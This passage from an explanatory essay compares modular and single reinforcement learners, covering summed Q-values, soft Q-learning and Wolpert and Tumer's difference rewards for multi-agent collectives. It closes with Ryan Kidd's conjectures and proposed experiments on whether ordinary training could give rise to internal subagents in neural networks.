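Some of this difference may come from the formula for the combined drive. Suppose one level is 2 below its target and the other three are on target. Correcting it normally earns the single learner √(2⁴) = 4. If another level is stuck at 20, which is 15 above its target, the same correction earns only

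√(15⁴ + 2⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.036,

less than a hundredth as much. The module responsible for that level earns 4 in either case. A single learner whose reward was the fall in the sum of the squared distances would also earn 4 in either case, because the stuck level would cancel out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single learner must be fragile. It may show only that this way of combining needs lets one hopeless need drown out the rest.

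### Why separate learners might need less experience

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular agent explores because its modules favour different actions. When the water module prevails, the agent crosses squares that the food module would never have chosen, and the food module learns what is there. It can learn from a trip it didn't favour because Q-learning estimates the value of the best continuation, whatever the agent does next.

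A well-trained single learner would also leave the food when its water ran low, so the explanation must concern the early part of the run, when the estimates are still poor. A single learner that makes few random moves can settle into the first habit that earns some reward. In the modular agent, a habit that serves one need leaves the other modules with growing deficits, and their changing Q-values can make the agent abandon it. Dulberg and colleagues proposed this hypothesis in 2022. Analysis in the 2023 article supports it, attributing both the agents' robustness to change and their ability to handle more needs to this built-in exploration and to more efficient representation.

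*Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the computational burden of standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of variables describing a situation. If each need has 10 distinguishable levels, four needs produce 10,000 combinations and eight produce 100 million. Separate learners that each track only one need have 40 or 80 levels to learn about in total. But in the 2022 experiment, every module received all four levels as input, so each first had to learn which three to ignore.

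### Would a better single learner close the gap?

More experience would close much of the gap between the single learner and the modular agent. In an undisturbed grid, the single learner reliably brought its levels to a range of targets by the end of training, and longer exploration improved its score, so the modular agent's advantage there is mainly that it learns faster. In a small, unchanging world, a single Q-learner that keeps a separate estimate for every move in every situation, and never stops trying them all, eventually learns the best behaviour for its reward. Adding up separate Q-values does not guarantee this.

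Mahajan and Seymour (2025), in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, demonstrate this weakness with a choice between two juices. They explicitly criticise the summing rule, both in the 2023 study and in earlier work by Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars, who devised it. In the example, an agent makes two successive moves, and its overall objective is the average of the two juice rewards. The amounts below are invented, but they reproduce the values in their example.

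| First move | Second move | Juice 1 | Juice 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Up | 7 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Left | Down | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Right | Up | 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Right | Down | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best plan is to go right and then up, which earns 4.5. The first module values left at 7, because it would go up next, and right at 2, because it would then go down. The second module values left at 3 and right at 8. Both moves average 5, so the modular agent has no reason to prefer either. If it picks at random and then makes the best second move, it earns 4 on average. Each module's estimate assumes that it will control the second move, but the body can make only one second move. More experience doesn't help, because each module's estimate is already correct for its own reward.

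The agent could instead use on-policy learning, which means learning from what its body actually does after each first move. The modules would then value left at 7 and 0 and right at 1 and 8, which average to the correct 3.5 and 4.5. But Mahajan and Seymour show that this method has a different problem when priorities shift. While the agent pursues juice 2, its estimates for juice 1 come to reflect behaviour aimed at juice 2, so they are wrong when juice 1 matters again.

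Their remedy is soft Q-learning, in which departing from a default way of behaving lowers the payoff, much as processing information does in Gottwald and Braun's model. Where ordinary Q-learning uses the value of the single best next move, soft Q-learning uses

V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)],

where E averages over the default behaviour and τ sets how heavily departures count. If the agent combines the modules' values with a matching formula, a weighted softmax, its behaviour is exactly the best for the combined reward. It can also adjust to new priorities by changing the weights, without learning everything again.

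The guarantee applies to a reward that combines the juices by the same softmax. When τ is small, this reward is close to the larger of the two amounts instead of their average. This suits an animal that can live on either juice, but not one that needs both food and water, because a lot of one can't replace the other. Mahajan and Seymour also simulated soft learners with rewards that were added together, and these did better than the summing rule too.

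Other methods improve learning without giving any part its own goal. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a reward for novelty made the simulated bird, which had a single planner, explore. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI describes a method that changes which past experiences an agent replays. In a game where agents collect wood and stone and make tools, this change raised the best score at the time from about 14 to 19, compared with about 50 for humans.

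Several learners can also pursue the same reward. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes ensembles, which are sets of different policies or value functions that an agent activates or weights as needed. One such method reduces interference between tasks by training several value functions on different samples of the agent's experience. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, each module specialises in a function rather than a need. The agent with the most specialised modules learned a navigation task better than less specialised agents, and it also did better on similar tasks it had never seen.

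Nobody tested these alternatives in the 2022 grid, so separate needs may still have an advantage that none of them can match. To show a strict advantage for division, an experiment would have to compare the modular agent with the best single learner given the same amount of experience, and the deep Q-network is only one candidate. Allowing unlimited practice wouldn't be a fair test either, because in a changing world the food may move by step 5,000, before a learner that needs 10,000 steps has caught up.

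### Private rewards that cannot harm the whole

Separate rewards can speed up learning without setting the learners against each other. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to do this in what they called collectives, groups of learners with one overall score. If all the learners receive that score as their reward, none has a reason to work against the group, but each has trouble telling the effect of its own actions from the effects of the others' actions.

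Suppose learner A can add 0 or 1 to the score, and learner B can add 0 or 10. While B chooses at random, A's reward varies by 10 regardless of what A does. If A tries each option 200 times, the two average rewards should differ by 1, with a standard error of 0.5. So A needs about 400 trials to learn, with reasonable confidence, that adding 1 is better.

Wolpert and Tumer's *difference reward* removes most of this noise. For learner i it is

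D_i = G(z) − G(z without i),

where z is the full set of the learners' choices and G is the overall score. In the example, A's difference reward is 1 if it contributes and 0 if it doesn't, whatever B does, so one trial of each option is enough.

The second term doesn't depend on what learner i chooses. If i changes its choice and turns z into z′, then

D_i(z′) − D_i(z) = G(z′) − G(z).

By changing its own choice, a learner can therefore raise its reward only if it raises the overall score by the same amount.

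In the example above, a reward for each learner's own contribution would have worked just as well. The choice of reward matters when the learners interfere with each other. Suppose two learners each choose between a rich patch with 10 units of food and a poor one with 4. If both choose the same patch, they split its food.

| A's patch | B's patch | Total food G | A's share | B's share | D_A | D_B |
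|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Rich | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rich | Poor | 14 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Poor | Rich | 14 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Poor | Poor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If each learner's reward is its own share, both go to the rich patch, because half of its 10 is more than the poor patch's 4, and together they collect 10. With difference rewards, a learner that finds the other at the rich patch earns 4 by going to the poor one and nothing by staying, so the two spread out and collect 14. Each learner would still earn more if it had the rich patch and the other had the poor one. But moving to the patch the other already occupies would reduce its own reward to 0, so neither has a reason to compete for the rich patch.

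The modules in the 2022 experiment have private rewards without this protection. A move that raises the water module's reward can lower the other three levels enough to worsen the overall score. An agent with difference rewards might learn as quickly without that risk, but calculating those rewards requires working out what would have happened without each learner. In the example with A and B, this takes simple subtraction. On the grid, removing the water module's Q-values could change the animal's whole path, so the agent would need a model of the grid to work out where it would have gone, and building that model takes experience. A reward based on one's own water level requires almost no experience to calculate, which may be a reason to accept some conflict when learning time is short.

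*Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) gives each robot in a swarm a separate learner for every direction its sensors face. When a neighbour comes too close on any side, all of the robot's learners select actions, and the robot combines them into one movement. The learners all work the same way and use a reward that the paper describes as aligned, which had already worked for robots with a single learner. One learner may favour moving left and another moving right, but only because each senses a different side of the robot.

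### Conjectures about how training might produce subagents

In all of these systems, a designer chooses the number of learners and each one's reward. In *Selection processes for subagents*, AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd asks whether ordinary training could produce a similar division in a neural network without a designer specifying it. The essay, which he describes as "rough thoughts", offers conjectures and proposes experiments but reports none. Kidd also considers it unsettled whether human brains contain subagents.

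His first conjecture concerns *circuit depth*, the number of steps a network can carry out one after another. Suppose an animal meets a predator and must fight or flee at the sixth step. Planning either response takes five steps, and the predator's speed becomes clear only at the fifth. The animal has no time to wait for this information before it starts planning, but it can prepare both plans at once in separate circuits and then choose between them. If planning requires something like an agent, the brain would then contain two. With more time, the animal could wait and use a single circuit to plan the right response.

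Kidd proposes testing this with a network that receives most of the relevant information at the start and one decisive fact only at its last layer. If he is right, the earlier layers should develop separate modules that each prepare a policy, and the last layer should choose between them. He admits the set-up is somewhat artificial. Finding such modules would not show that they conflict, because circuits that plan a fight and an escape can both serve survival. They would conflict only if each kept promoting its own plan after the network received the decisive fact, in this case the predator's speed.

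The second conjecture is that before training produces one large circuit that balances all the goals, it may produce several small circuits, each with its own goal, and a mechanism that switches between them. Training adjusts a network's connection strengths little by little, and Kidd suspects that it finds small circuits more easily than large ones because more of the possible settings of those strengths contain them.

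Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit works only if each connection strength it uses falls within a particular tenth of its range. A circuit with 10 connections then exists in one out of 10^10 settings, and four separate circuits of that size exist together in one out of 10^40. A single circuit would be far rarer than the four together if it had 60 connections (one in 10^60), but far more common if it had 30 (one in 10^30). Kidd's argument compares the large circuit with each of the small ones. On this simple count, though, separate circuits are more common only if the single circuit needs more connections than all of them and the overseer combined. If the goals can share much of their circuitry, the bias towards small circuits favours a single controller.

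A comment on the essay suggests testing this by having a network estimate the median of two equal-sized groups of numbers pooled together. If every number in the first group is lower than every number in the second, two circuits can contribute to the same estimate by searching for opposite things. One finds the highest number in the first group, the other finds the lowest in the second, and the median is halfway between them. The task divides less well as the groups overlap more, so an experimenter could vary the overlap to see when separate circuits appear.

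Kidd also conjectures that goals that vary by module favour specialised subagents. If an animal always needs food but only sometimes has to hide from predators, learning or evolution may more easily add a separate hiding system than rebuild the one that finds food. Damage to one system would also leave the other intact, as in Bisin and Iantchev's argument about mutations.

This conjecture has some support with regard to structure. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, a system turns two inputs into two outputs, and its goal alternates between turning (1, 1) into (1, 1) and turning (1, −1) into (1, −1). A system that sends the average of both inputs to each output meets the first goal but fails the second, since it produces (0, 0). The only wiring that meets both goals connects each input to its own output, and the system evolves towards that wiring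 as the goals alternate.

However, two separate wires have no goals, so the model supports the part of Kidd's conjecture about modules but not the part about subagents. An experimenter could test the second part by training a network on alternating needs and then blocking one module's usual way of influencing behaviour. A subagent should find another way to get its food, while a module without goals would keep producing the same output.
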